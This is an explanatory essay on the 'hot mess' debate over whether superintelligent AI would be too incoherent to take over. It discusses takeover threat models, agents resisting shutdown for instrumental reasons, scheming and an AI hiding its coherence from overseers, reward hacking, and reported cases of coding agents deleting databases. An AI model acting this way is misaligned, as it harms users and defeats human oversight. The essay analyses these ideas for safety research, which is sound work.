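# Would an incoherent superintelligence defeat itself? Self-sabotage, human dominance and the difficulty of alignment

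## What incoherence and self-sabotage mean in the argument about AI

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), describing a superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

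Researchers disagree about how a superintelligent AI would go wrong. Some have long worried that it would pursue an unintended goal with great skill and persistence. Others expect it to be disorganised, as people are, and to work against itself, which would make it less of a threat. Their critics reply that people often work against themselves and still dominate the planet.

The current dispute dates from March 2023, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, published *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and supported this with a small survey of scientists. Readers objected on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the debate about AI risk. In January 2026, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, studied the question with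 measurements instead of a survey. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, criticised the paper in February. One of the paper's authors joined the long discussion that followed, much of which was about what "coherent" means.

### Alignment, utility functions and instrumental goals

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, divides the difficulty into choosing a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence ("outer alignment") and getting any particular goal into the system ("inner alignment"). Misalignment, broadly defined, is any mismatch between what an AI does or pursues and what its makers intended, including erratic behavior. Sohl-Dickstein uses the word this way. Hägele and colleagues use it more narrowly, for consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and treat incoherence as a separate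 kind of failure. Readers of both texts can easily mistake this difference in vocabulary for a disagreement.

To make "pursuing a goal" precise, theorists use a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

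EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose U is the number of paperclips. One plan yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another has an even chance of yielding 300 or none. The expected values of U are 100 and 150, so the agent chooses the second plan.

An instrumental goal is something, such as having resources or not being switched off, that helps with almost any further aim. Let p be the probability that someone switches an agent off, and let U_on and U_off be its expected utility if it keeps running and if it is switched off. Its overall expected utility is (1 − p) × U_on + p × U_off. Whenever U_on is larger than U_off, lowering p raises this total, whatever the agent values and even if it has no fear of death.

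MIRI makes the same point about attempts to change an AI's goal. An agent that maximises goal 1 judges a switch to goal 2 by how well the switch would serve goal 1, and it usually looks bad by that standard. Resources and influence also help with most goals. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be.

### The standard argument and the step in doubt

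Sohl-Dickstein lays out the usual case for catastrophe from misaligned AI in four steps:

1. Developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the machines, will produce superintelligence.
3. A superintelligent machine will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal it has. **(This step assumes steady pursuit of one goal.)**
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the result is disaster, because seizing power is a useful intermediate step towards so many goals.

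He objects that the third step contains two claims and that people notice only one of them. One is that the machine will be very capable. The other, which is taken for granted, is that it will direct all its ability at one well-defined goal for long enough to take over the world in pursuit of it. He calls this second property supercoherence, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. Hägele and colleagues identify the same assumption. They write that the frightening scenario needs systems that pursue the wrong objective and also "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon".

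MIRI's researchers argue for this rather than merely assume it. They say that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. In a large world that keeps upsetting plans, an agent that finishes long tasks must be good at adapting and disposed to return to the task each time something interrupts it. Their example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics as soon as an opponent blocks a plan but keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does.

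MIRI's argument is serious, but it may establish less than the third step requires. It supports tenacity within a task, but may not support a single goal across all of an agent's tasks. A contractor, for example, can pursue a building project tenaciously for a year without having one goal that also covers family and weekends.

### Three senses of "coherent"

Coherence generally means the degree to which a system's actions serve one consistent set of goals. But participants in the debate about AI use the word for at least three narrower properties, and a system can have some of these without the others.

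Behaviour has **single-goal coherence** when one fixed goal describes it well, as is true of Stockfish and of a thermostat. Describing it well means that a reasonably short description of the goal accounts for most of what the agent does. Without that requirement, any behaviour would count as coherent, because some utility function always fits it. For example, every agent perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact record of what it did and 0 to everything else, but that function predicts nothing. Single-goal coherence is therefore a matter of degree and partly of judgement.

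In one sense, a system is coherent if it does the same thing each time it meets the same situation. Hägele and colleagues measured a version of this by giving language models the same task many times and computing the share of a model's total error that changes from try to try, a number between 0 and 1. They first called this share "incoherence" and now call it "error-incoherence". In the LessWrong discussion, one author acknowledged that the original name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact one. The author added that the paper did not study two separate properties, how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single transcript go together.

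The third sense of coherence is **internal coordination**, which means that an agent's parts work together over time rather than against each other. One commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* compared the parts to waves, which can reinforce each other or cancel out. The same commenter described a milder failure, in which the parts don't interfere with each other but aren't coordinated either. A well-coordinated agent can have very complicated values, so it need not be as simple as a thermostat.

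Sohl-Dickstein's own wording combines two of these. His survey asked raters, in a single question, how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. A thermostat does better than Google on the first count because it does only one thing, but that is little evidence of whether Google's departments undermine each other's work.

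Consistency across tries is the easiest of the three to measure but, taken alone, the least informative about goals. The February post points out that a rock is perfectly consistent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. A commenter raised the opposite case, noting that in many games the best strategy is to randomise. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random with equal probability, so its moves vary from game to game while its goal stays the same. David Johnston, or anyone else defending the measure, can fairly reply that the question is what happens at high capability, so rocks are irrelevant.

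Johnston, whose comment under the post led its writer to make several corrections, gave that reply himself.

A person can be coherent in one sense and not in another. The essay *Cohering and decohering* (2023) describes someone who is supposed to be cooking, drifts from a book to Twitter, smells something odd and looks up to find the food on fire. The cook turns off the gas, runs for the extinguisher and puts out the flames. Internal coordination is close to complete for those few minutes, but single-goal coherence over the whole evening is poor, because no one aim explains the reading, the scrolling and the response to the fire. Conversely, someone who makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February is highly consistent from year to year but badly coordinated internally.

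Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, the same question about disconnection, and it answered differently on nearly every sample. This shows very low consistency across tries, but not how orderly each answer was. One can imagine a system that draws a goal at random at the start of each run and then pursues it faultlessly to the end. It would be inconsistent across tries but well coordinated within each. Johnston doubted that such a system would be stable. He argued that if it can lose track of its goal between runs, it can probably lose track of it from one day to the next, and then it flails. If he is right, systems that are incoherent in one of these senses tend to be incoherent in the other, even though the definitions are distinct, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

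### Relative and absolute coherence

Another commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* proposed a distinction between relative and absolute coherence, which applies across the other three. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of those parts would allow. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can coordinate at all. Because relative coherence is a fraction and absolute coherence is an amount, the first can fall while the second rises.

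The commenter's example is Google, which is probably less coherent today, in the relative sense, than when it had fewer than ten employees. A group that small wastes little effort working at cross purposes, while the present company wastes a great deal but can still do far more. Learning can also make one person more capable but less coherent. A student who crams a mathematics textbook becomes better at mathematics by learning to solve its problems, but has not connected the new theorems with anything else and would not recognise most of the places where they apply. An infant, by contrast, has about five possible actions and may coordinate them nearly perfectly to get food and sleep.

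An earlier essay, *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, makes a similar distinction. "Counting-down" coherence, the kind that economists' axioms of rational choice describe, is the absence of visible waste. A mind that lacks it may accept a series of trades that leaves it steadily poorer.

Distinguishing relative from absolute coherence changes much of the dispute over the hot mess theory. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that smarter things are less coherent is plausible for relative coherence, and the commenter who drew the distinction mostly accepts it there. The claim is much harder to believe for absolute coherence, because completing a long, complicated task is close to what people mean by capability.

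### Kinds of self-sabotage

An agent sabotages itself when its actions defeat its own aims. This can happen in several ways, and greater capability would not necessarily prevent all of them.

Sometimes an agent has conflicting goals at the same time, and progress on one undoes progress on another. For example, a government might subsidise a crop while paying farmers to leave their fields empty. Sometimes an agent's goals change over time, so that it abandons what it built earlier. A person who makes a New Year's resolution and later gives it up has this kind of conflict, between their earlier and later selves.

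In faulty execution, an agent has a single, steady goal but fails to achieve it through error, distraction or bad judgement. In the blog post that accompanied their paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. This is faulty execution if the system's attention merely wandered, but a change of goals if it had come to prefer poetry to running the plant, and the two problems need different remedies.

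Lastly, "self-sabotage" in ordinary speech often suggests a wish to fail. This sense plays almost no part in the dispute. An agent that wished to fail could still be coherent in the single-goal sense, just as a chess program built to lose every game would pursue one goal as consistently as Stockfish, which is built to win.

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes in carrying out its plans, since this is a large part of what being more capable means. But greater capability does not automatically stop its goals from conflicting or changing. An agent can become better at everything it attempts and still attempt things that undo each other. Predictions that a superintelligence will sabotage itself are therefore more plausible when they are based on its goals than on its mistakes.

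### The three claims at issue

The first claim is that incoherence is reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that building very capable AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, and that people should worry less about extinction by that route. He still expects harms, though ones more like industrial accidents, and he supports work on alignment. He does not make the stronger claim that an incoherent superintelligence would defeat its own aims and so could never overpower anyone.

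Critics respond that humans are a counterexample, because they have conflicting and changing goals, constantly sabotage themselves, and still decide what happens to gorillas and forests. Someone can accept the hot mess theory's claim that intelligence brings disorder and still deny that disorder brings safety, because the threat to gorillas comes from how much humans can accomplish, however much effort they waste.

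The third claim is that incoherence makes alignment harder. An AI can't keep to the goal its developers intend unless it can keep to some goal, and if its aims shift, developers have little to correct or check. This claim is compatible with a modest form of the first, since an incoherent AI could be both worse at seizing power and harder to steer. If the strong form were true and the system always defeated itself before it could do serious damage, the difficulty of aligning it would matter mainly to people who wanted useful work from it.

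## The case that an incoherent superintelligence would defeat its own aims

Sohl-Dickstein argues for a modest version of the reassuring view, and he leaves one of its steps unwritten. Jakub Kraus published a critical summary of the post soon afterwards. A commenter under that summary, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, was unsure why incoherence was supposed to be good news and guessed that the AI would sabotage itself. With that step written in, the argument runs as follows:

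1. Taking over the world is a means. An AI would do it only because it helped with some further goal.
2. A takeover needs a long plan. The plan works only if the AI still has the same goal at the end and doesn't undo its own work on the way.
3. More intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, so a superintelligence would probably change its aims and undo its own work.
4. A superintelligence is therefore unlikely to carry through a takeover in pursuit of a misaligned goal.
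5. It will still do harm, but the harm will resemble industrial accidents and misinformation.

Most people on both sides accept that a takeover would be a means to some other goal, since the standard argument for catastrophe also depends on this. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that it would take an enormous amount of effort. She gives the example that controlling the universe would probably help her find good romance, but would take so much effort that the idea isn't worth considering. A takeover would also take time, so it may not help with short-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to start saving up for better coaching. These doubts apply even to a perfectly coherent AI if its goals are modest or short-term.

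The argument depends mostly on the premise about long plans, and at least one critic accepts much of that premise. The first commenter under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* agreed that less coherent AIs would struggle to take over the world, but expected them to struggle in the marketplace too.

But the premise is much more plausible for some kinds of incoherence than for others. Suppose an AI's goal is to make paperclips in January and postage stamps in March. Its wire-bending machines are useless by March, but it can still use the money and computers it gathered, so it keeps most of its power. Conflict between simultaneous goals does more damage. If one part of a system hoards computers while another gives them away, the system accumulates none. So the argument is fairly strong for an AI that works against itself or can't finish anything, but weak for one whose goals only change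 over time.

### Reasons to expect incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein started with people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet yet keep undermining themselves. He saw no clear sign that smarter people are more consistent, and his small survey of scientists suggested the same about animals, organisations and AI models. His other reasons concern how AI systems work and don't depend on anyone's ratings.

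Complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is very demanding. A system that can write software, negotiate and run a laboratory has far more ways to stray from such a goal than a thermostat does. Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose range of possible states and actions grows as they get larger.

This argument is persuasive about a system that nobody is steering, but less so about one that developers train hard to finish tasks. The chess engine Stockfish is vastly more complicated than a thermostat, yet it pursues its goal just as reliably. But chess is a small, closed world, so we can't conclude from Stockfish that a system would be as reliable in an open one.

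Another reason is that a trained model isn't necessarily maximising whatever its training rewarded, as Sohl-Dickstein explains. A language model first learns by predicting text, but almost nobody uses it just for that. When people use it for other tasks, the original objective no longer applies, and it may not be clear that the model's behaviour optimises anything.

A model's objective may change even during training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers often reuse data from earlier versions of the model, and they often train two models together: an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good those actions are. The critic's estimates change as it learns, which changes what the actor is trained to do, and the actor's new behaviour then gives the critic different actions to assess. Sohl-Dickstein compares this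 process to a non-conservative dynamical system, which can circle forever, like a leaf in a whirlpool, without steadily reducing any quantity.

That is a good argument against inferring a model's goal from its training objective, but it doesn't show that the model will lack a steady goal. Sohl-Dickstein himself observes that evolution isn't optimising an objective function either. His example is peacocks' tails, which help individual males compete but make the species less fit. Evolution still produced wolves, which pursue their prey quite steadily.

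Hägele and colleagues leave the question more open. They write that a language model that has learned only to predict text is not an optimiser, and that developers have to train it both to pursue goals effectively and to pursue the goals they intend. Nobody knows which of these properties will prove more robust. If effectiveness does, the result could be the standard catastrophe, in which a system effectively pursues goals its developers didn't intend, whereas a system whose good intentions are more robust would be more like a well-meaning employee who keeps losing track of the task.

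The way models have misbehaved so far also supports this case. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein wrote that when language models do something unexpected, they do something ill-conceived and are almost never pursuing some other clearly defined goal. A small change in the wording of the request, or in the random seed, often changes what they do. Hägele and colleagues cite a newer case, in which a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database and then apologised for its "catastrophic failure" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, *Fortune*). It is hard to name a goal that the deletion served.

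Later evidence has weakened this reason more than the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists behaviours that people have since seen in AI systems, including laziness and obsessions but also deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking the software environment. Blackmail needs a victim, a threat and something to gain, so it is harder to explain as incoherence than deleting a database for no reason. The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is, and it includes no example of a model pursuing one goal for months, but it does make goal-directed misbehaviour harder to dismiss as rare.

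### Weaker forms of goal-directedness

Grace had questioned the same step of the standard argument half a year before Sohl-Dickstein did. She argued that advanced AI might pursue goals in a weaker sense than the argument requires, but she didn't predict that it would sabotage itself.

The standard argument applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, because even harmless-sounding goals can bring such an agent into conflict with others. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would be rivals if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

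However, no physical system can do the calculations that perfect maximisation would require. Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for real systems that push towards goals without being maximisers, and she puts them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is much further. Humans may not be very far along, but she finds them close enough to maximisers "to be alarming".

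She is most interested in what she calls weak pseudo-agents, systems that resemble maximisers less than people do. For example, a machine could reliably tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't search for strange new routes to a tidy house, and nothing would push it to become more coherent, because none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself.

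Whether companies would build such systems depends partly on money. Customers value goal-directed AI because they don't have to work out how to reach an objective themselves. But if the standard argument is right about how hard maximisers are to handle, they should also cause many smaller problems for users who describe their goals imperfectly. Grace expects the market to favour AI that is goal-directed enough to be useful, but not so much that the side effects outweigh the benefit. She notes that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules to ones who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market will probably still favour more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some side effects fall on other people.

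Grace accepts that there is pressure towards coherence, and defended that idea in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She later argued that the strength of this pressure is finite and unmeasured, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster.

An incoherent mind that tries to repair itself may also fail. In Grace's example, a mind prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is just as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

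She gives corporations as an everyday example. Their goals don't match the public's, they seek power, and they can do things no individual could. By reasoning much like the argument about AI, we should therefore expect them to destroy the world. If they won't because they aren't coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI has to show that AI would be.

This is a different reason for reassurance from Sohl-Dickstein's. The tidying machine does its job well, and it has no goal of tidying the whole world that would lead it to act outside the house. A world full of such systems could be safe without any of them being incoherent or defeating its own aims.

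But the machine is harmless largely because it is brittle, which makes it poorly suited to work that often involves new situations. One reply to Grace was that such narrow systems can exist but won't matter. That reply is too dismissive if they end up doing most of the economy's work, but it is more convincing if even a few companies build something more adaptable.

A messy system isn't necessarily brittle. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes "messy" goal-directedness, which arises from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires instead of a distinct goal with a separate engine for pursuing it. It also describes systems whose apparent goal pursuit breaks down when their circumstances change a little. People are messy, yet they adapt to new circumstances all the time. The evidence would be reassuring only if it showed brittleness or real internal conflict, because a messy system could have neither.

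Amodei accepts much of the criticism of the standard argument but is not much reassured by it. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex than pursuers of a single narrow goal, with a wide range of humanlike motivations that come from training on human writing. But models also develop many strange behaviours, and he expects some of these to be focused and persistent and some to be destructive. For instance, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game and that the way to win is to eliminate all the other players. An AI could act on this delusion quite coherently. This sort of danger doesn't require a lifelong goal, only one sufficiently long stretch of coherent behaviour.

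### Accidents in place of takeover

Sohl-Dickstein states his prediction about harm most precisely in a footnote, using the statistical terms bias and variance. Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same on every try, and variance is the part that changes between tries. In the standard story, a superintelligence's errors are mostly bias, so when it does something people don't want, it is reliably pursuing some other goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects the errors to be mostly variance, so that the unwanted actions don't serve any consistent goal.

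That is why he compares the harm to industrial accidents. A refinery fire can kill many people, but nobody is resisting the fire brigade or planning another fire. Investigators can find the cause, and other refineries can fix the same fault. An AI pursuing a takeover, by contrast, would treat the investigators as an obstacle.

Small accidents of this kind already happen. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code destroyed the database of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using it to update a website. The tool could do this because it had access to the database. On the accident view, an agent's access limits the harm it can cause. An erratic agent with access to a power grid could cause a far larger accident without being any more ambitious.

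Inconsistent errors also have the practical advantage that people can often get rid of them by asking again. Hägele and colleagues point this out, but they add that many actions in the real world are irreversible. A second attempt may give a better answer to a question, but it won't restore a deleted database.

### Whether an incoherent AI would give itself away

Sohl-Dickstein gives a second reason to be reassured, which doesn't depend on whether an incoherent AI would defeat itself. An AI that coherently pursues a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with human interests, and then turn on people. Researchers use the word scheming for behaving well while observed in order to pursue a different goal later. He argues that an incoherent AI would be much less of a surprise, because its incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development.

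Kraus was sceptical, and asked whether it had been obvious at every stage of development that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, was incoherent. It is a slightly odd example, since an image generator has few chances to work against itself. But it also illustrates the problem that conflicting goals show up only in situations where they conflict, and developers may not test those situations. Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that arose in training might not appear in testing or small-scale use.

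Testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, at random, and its developers test it 1,000 times. The chance that they see no disaster is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent. If customers then run the model a million times, they should expect about 100 disasters. The claim that the problem would be "obvious at every stage" is plausible for a model that is incoherent most of the time, but it becomes less plausible as models become more capable and reliable.

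Kraus also objected that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. The claim that a truly incoherent AI would be easy to recognise survives this objection, but people can't safely conclude from a system's messy performance that it has no steady goal. Sohl-Dickstein had suggested watching for the point at which AI systems become more intelligent and more coherent together, as a warning that the frightening kind of misalignment might be coming. A system that hid its coherence could keep that warning from appearing. It would have to pretend very convincingly and accept doing worse at some tasks, so this seems a more serious worry about future systems than about those of 2023.

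People also don't always act on the problems they see. Nolan reported the Replit deletion in July 2025, yet by March 2026, when Nolan told Grigorev's story as one of several, excitement about AI coding had reached a "fever-pitch". People had kept adopting coding agents despite their public failures. That may have been reasonable, since a useful tool can be worth an occasional lost database, but it means that early warnings help only to the extent that developers and customers act on them.

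### What the view does not claim

Sohl-Dickstein still considers AI dangerous. He supports alignment work, warns that both kinds of misalignment carry risks, and lists other routes to human extinction or permanent oppression that seem to him at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. These include a world war in which every side uses AI to direct weapons of mass destruction, and a state that orders a well-aligned superintelligence to make everyone compliant forever. According to Kraus, he later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was worryingly plausible.

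Part of his doubt about a takeover concerns forecasting rather than coherence. He thinks it is nearly impossible to predict anything that involves several uncertain steps, and that a misaligned superintelligence is about as likely as any other specific forecast resting on a chain of untested assumptions. Kraus thought this much too strong. The difficulty of forecasting is a reason to be uncertain about the scenario, but it doesn't by itself make the scenario improbable.

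There is also a kind of coherent failure that the accident prediction doesn't cover. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

BIAS_MESA is the average gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards. BIAS_SPEC is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Suppose a company trains an AI to raise its customer satisfaction ratings. The AI shows BIAS_MESA if it consistently does something that doesn't raise ratings. If the best way to raise them is to flatter customers instead of helping them, the objective has BIAS_SPEC, and a more capable AI will discover this sooner.

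Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify objectives poorly, BIAS_SPEC will dominate as greater capability drives the other errors towards zero. They believe their experiments largely avoided this problem because the tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and software tests, had well-defined targets. A company that wants an AI to serve its customers well has no such target. The prediction of accidents is therefore more convincing for goals that nobody trained for than for badly chosen goals that developers did train for. In their blog post, the researchers say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem. They recommend giving relatively more attention to it and to reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

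## The reply that humans sabotage themselves and still dominate the planet

The commenter who guessed that Sohl-Dickstein was relying on self-sabotage was not reassured by it. Under Kraus's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter wrote that people certainly sabotage themselves but still control the Earth, and that humans decide the fate of gorillas and trees, even though trees don't sabotage themselves.

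The reply is that Sohl-Dickstein's own evidence undermines the comfort people draw from it. He cites humans as evidence that intelligent agents are incoherent, but humans are also the clearest case of one species deciding what happens to the others. He could answer that people are coherent enough to dominate, but then an AI would need only as much coherence as people have, and the standard argument wouldn't need supercoherence.

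Gorillas are a better comparison than trees. A tree is coherent mainly in that a simple description predicts its behavior. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post imagined putting an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water, and pointed out that a thirsty oak wouldn't pull it. The oak's consistency is little use outside its normal surroundings, so its helplessness against a chainsaw is weak evidence about whether coherence protects anyone. Gorillas can solve problems and adapt to new situations, yet people still decide how much forest they keep. The comparison works even if gorillas are no more coherent than people, as long as people are roughly as messy as Sohl-Dickstein says.

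### An amoeba's case for not worrying about humans

A commenter on LessWrong attacked the same step more formally, by writing out the premise that the reassuring argument seemed to need:

1. A more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent.
2. More powerful agents are less coherent.
3. Therefore, more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones.
4. Humans will be weaker than a superintelligence, so it can't harm them.

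The commenter then rewrote the opening of Sohl-Dickstein's post as if an amoeba had written it about humans. Some amoebas fear that the owner of a food factory will tell a human to produce as much food as possible, and that the human will exterminate amoebas with bleach and soap and cover the Earth in crops. The sceptical amoeba answers that this assumes humans will be supercoherent. It argues that amoebas, the smartest creatures they know of, are already inconsistent and undermine themselves. It also cites a survey which found that smarter things are even less coherent. It concludes that humans are unlikely to use superamoeba skill to pursue a goal that is bad for amoebas.

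The reasoning is the same as in the original, but people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. The commenter had also broken thermostats that were controlling the temperature perfectly coherently, and noted that Congress, however disorganised, passes laws that bind Sohl-Dickstein.

The parody refutes the first premise, but Sohl-Dickstein never asserts that premise and expects incoherent AI to cause accidents. The parody is therefore most effective against the stronger view that an incoherent superintelligence would be harmless. It also challenges his advice to worry less about extinction, because it shows that a powerful agent can do great harm to others without having a consistent goal that involves them.

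How much harm is another question. The same commenter observed that amoebas live wherever humans do, including on and inside people. Humans kill them in enormous numbers but barely affect whether amoebas continue to exist. Another participant said similarly that hunting down every ant would be a poor use of energy, even though ants are nutritious. This participant thought that a hot mess of a superintelligence could still threaten human existence, but probably only if humans were a real threat to it and there was more of a conflict.

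The ant example is reassuring only if people resemble ants in the relevant ways. Ants and amoebas are small, breed quickly and can live on what larger creatures leave behind. A female gorilla gives birth only every four to six years, and her group needs a large area of forest. Humans also breed slowly, and they need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. If a much more powerful agent started using land and energy for its own purposes, humans' position would be closer to the gorillas', even if the agent never hunted anyone.

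### The extent of human dominance

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the biomass of each group of organisms by the weight of its carbon. Humans came to about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock to about 0.1 billion, and all wild mammals, including whales, to about 0.007 billion. By these figures, wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of the total for mammals, and livestock outweigh them roughly 14 to 1.

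Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed estimate in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, using body weight instead of carbon. They put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and marine mammals at about 40 million, compared with about 390 million for humans and 630 million for livestock. Wild species therefore make up about 2 per cent of the total weight of land mammals.

Biomass is an imperfect measure of dominance. Plants outweigh all animals many times over, and nobody thinks they dominate the planet. The figures for mammals are better evidence of human dominance because people chose how many cattle and pigs to raise and cleared much of the land that wild mammals had used.

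Humans planned very little of this. The baiji, a freshwater dolphin, lived only in China's Yangtze River. Fishermen were trying to catch fish, but their hooks and nets also killed dolphins, and shipping and construction damaged the river. Turvey and colleagues (2007) searched the baiji's range for six weeks in late 2006 and didn't find one. They concluded in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* that the baiji was probably extinct.

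Chinese law protected the baiji, and conservationists had proposed moving the survivors to a reserve, but other people, who had nothing against the dolphin, kept killing it. This was a conflict between simultaneous goals, in the terms used earlier, and it didn't help the baiji because the fishing and shipping never stopped. Mountain gorillas have fared better. Rangers and vets have protected them from poachers and disease, and their number has risen above 1,000. But in both cases people, not the animals, decided which human goal won.

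### How people defeat themselves

People do work against their own interests. Baumeister and Scher (1988) reviewed the psychological research on this in *Self-defeating behavior patterns among normal individuals* and found no evidence that normal adults both foresee and want the harm they do to themselves. In the debate about AI, too, "self-sabotage" seldom involves a wish to fail.

Baumeister and Scher explained the behaviour in two other ways. In a trade-off, someone accepts a foreseeable harm to get something else, often something more immediate, as when a person skips medical treatment because it is unpleasant. In a counterproductive strategy, someone seeks a good result but chooses a method that backfires, without foreseeing the harm. Examples include persisting with a hopeless project and bargaining so hard that a good deal falls through.

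*Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success* (Berglas and Jones, 1978) shows how a trade-off can look like pure self-sabotage. Berglas and Jones gave students a test and told them they had done very well. Some had worked on solvable problems, so the praise made sense. Others had worked mostly on unsolvable ones, so they had no idea how they had succeeded or whether they could do it again.

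Before a second test, the researchers offered the students a choice of two drugs, one said to improve their performance and one said to impair it. Men who had received the puzzling praise were much more likely to choose the drug said to impair them. The researchers did not find the same clear effect in women. The usual interpretation is that the drug gave these men an excuse, because if they did badly they could blame it and go on believing they were clever.

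This student sacrifices a good score to protect his reputation or his opinion of himself, and he protects them quite skilfully. Greater intelligence might make him better at inventing excuses without making him less inclined to use them, whereas it would probably help someone who was simply bargaining badly.

This evidence supports the claim that people are messy, but it also suggests that their self-sabotage has limits. A student who handicaps himself before a test can still get dressed, find the room and fill in the answers. Most human self-sabotage likewise wastes effort and sometimes ruins a life, but leaves most ordinary competence intact. Humanity's success is therefore evidence about agents whose self-sabotage is partial, and much weaker evidence about an AI that undid nearly everything it did.

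### Congress with unlimited power

Kraus questioned whether an agent must be supercoherent to seek power as a means to its goals. He asked readers to imagine giving the power to achieve almost anything they wanted to a random person or to the US Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's raters had placed among the least coherent organisations. Kraus thought either would pursue instrumental goals effectively despite being a hot mess, and concluded that an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent to do so.

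Conflicting final goals can still lead to the same instrumental goals. Suppose a legislature has five equal factions, each with a different favourite project, and every project needs money. No project can get more than one faction's support, but all five factions may vote to raise taxes. The legislature could then accumulate a great deal of money without being able to agree on how to spend it.

Real factions don't always cooperate even that far, because each may worry that its rivals will control the money. In the winter of 2018–19, a dispute over funding for a border wall shut down part of the US federal government for 35 days, and hundreds of thousands of employees missed paychecks. Despite this self-sabotage, the government went on collecting taxes, and its armed forces remained the most powerful in the world.

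In Kraus's example, Congress starts with almost unlimited power, but the reassuring argument is largely about whether an incoherent agent could ever get that far. An agent that can already achieve anything doesn't need a long plan. The example makes it plausible that a hot mess would use power to secure more power, but we would need other evidence that a hot mess can become powerful in the first place. Human history is the obvious place to look for it.

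### Whether individuals or institutions dominate

One unarmed person is no match for a gorilla. Humans are powerful because they cooperate in large numbers and inherit what earlier generations learned. Many institutions also exist partly to catch individual mistakes. An auditor checks the bookkeeper's figures, and an appeal court can reverse a judge's decision. Written instructions let a forgetful person do a job that someone else worked out.

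Individual people are inconsistent, but perhaps they dominate the planet through organisations, such as those that clear forests, which might be much less so. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that structured internal rules may let organisations direct many people towards a more coherent goal than those people could achieve alone. He doesn't think that groups always improve on their members, though, and in a footnote he quotes Terry Pratchett's joke that a mob's IQ is that of its dumbest member divided by the number of mobsters.

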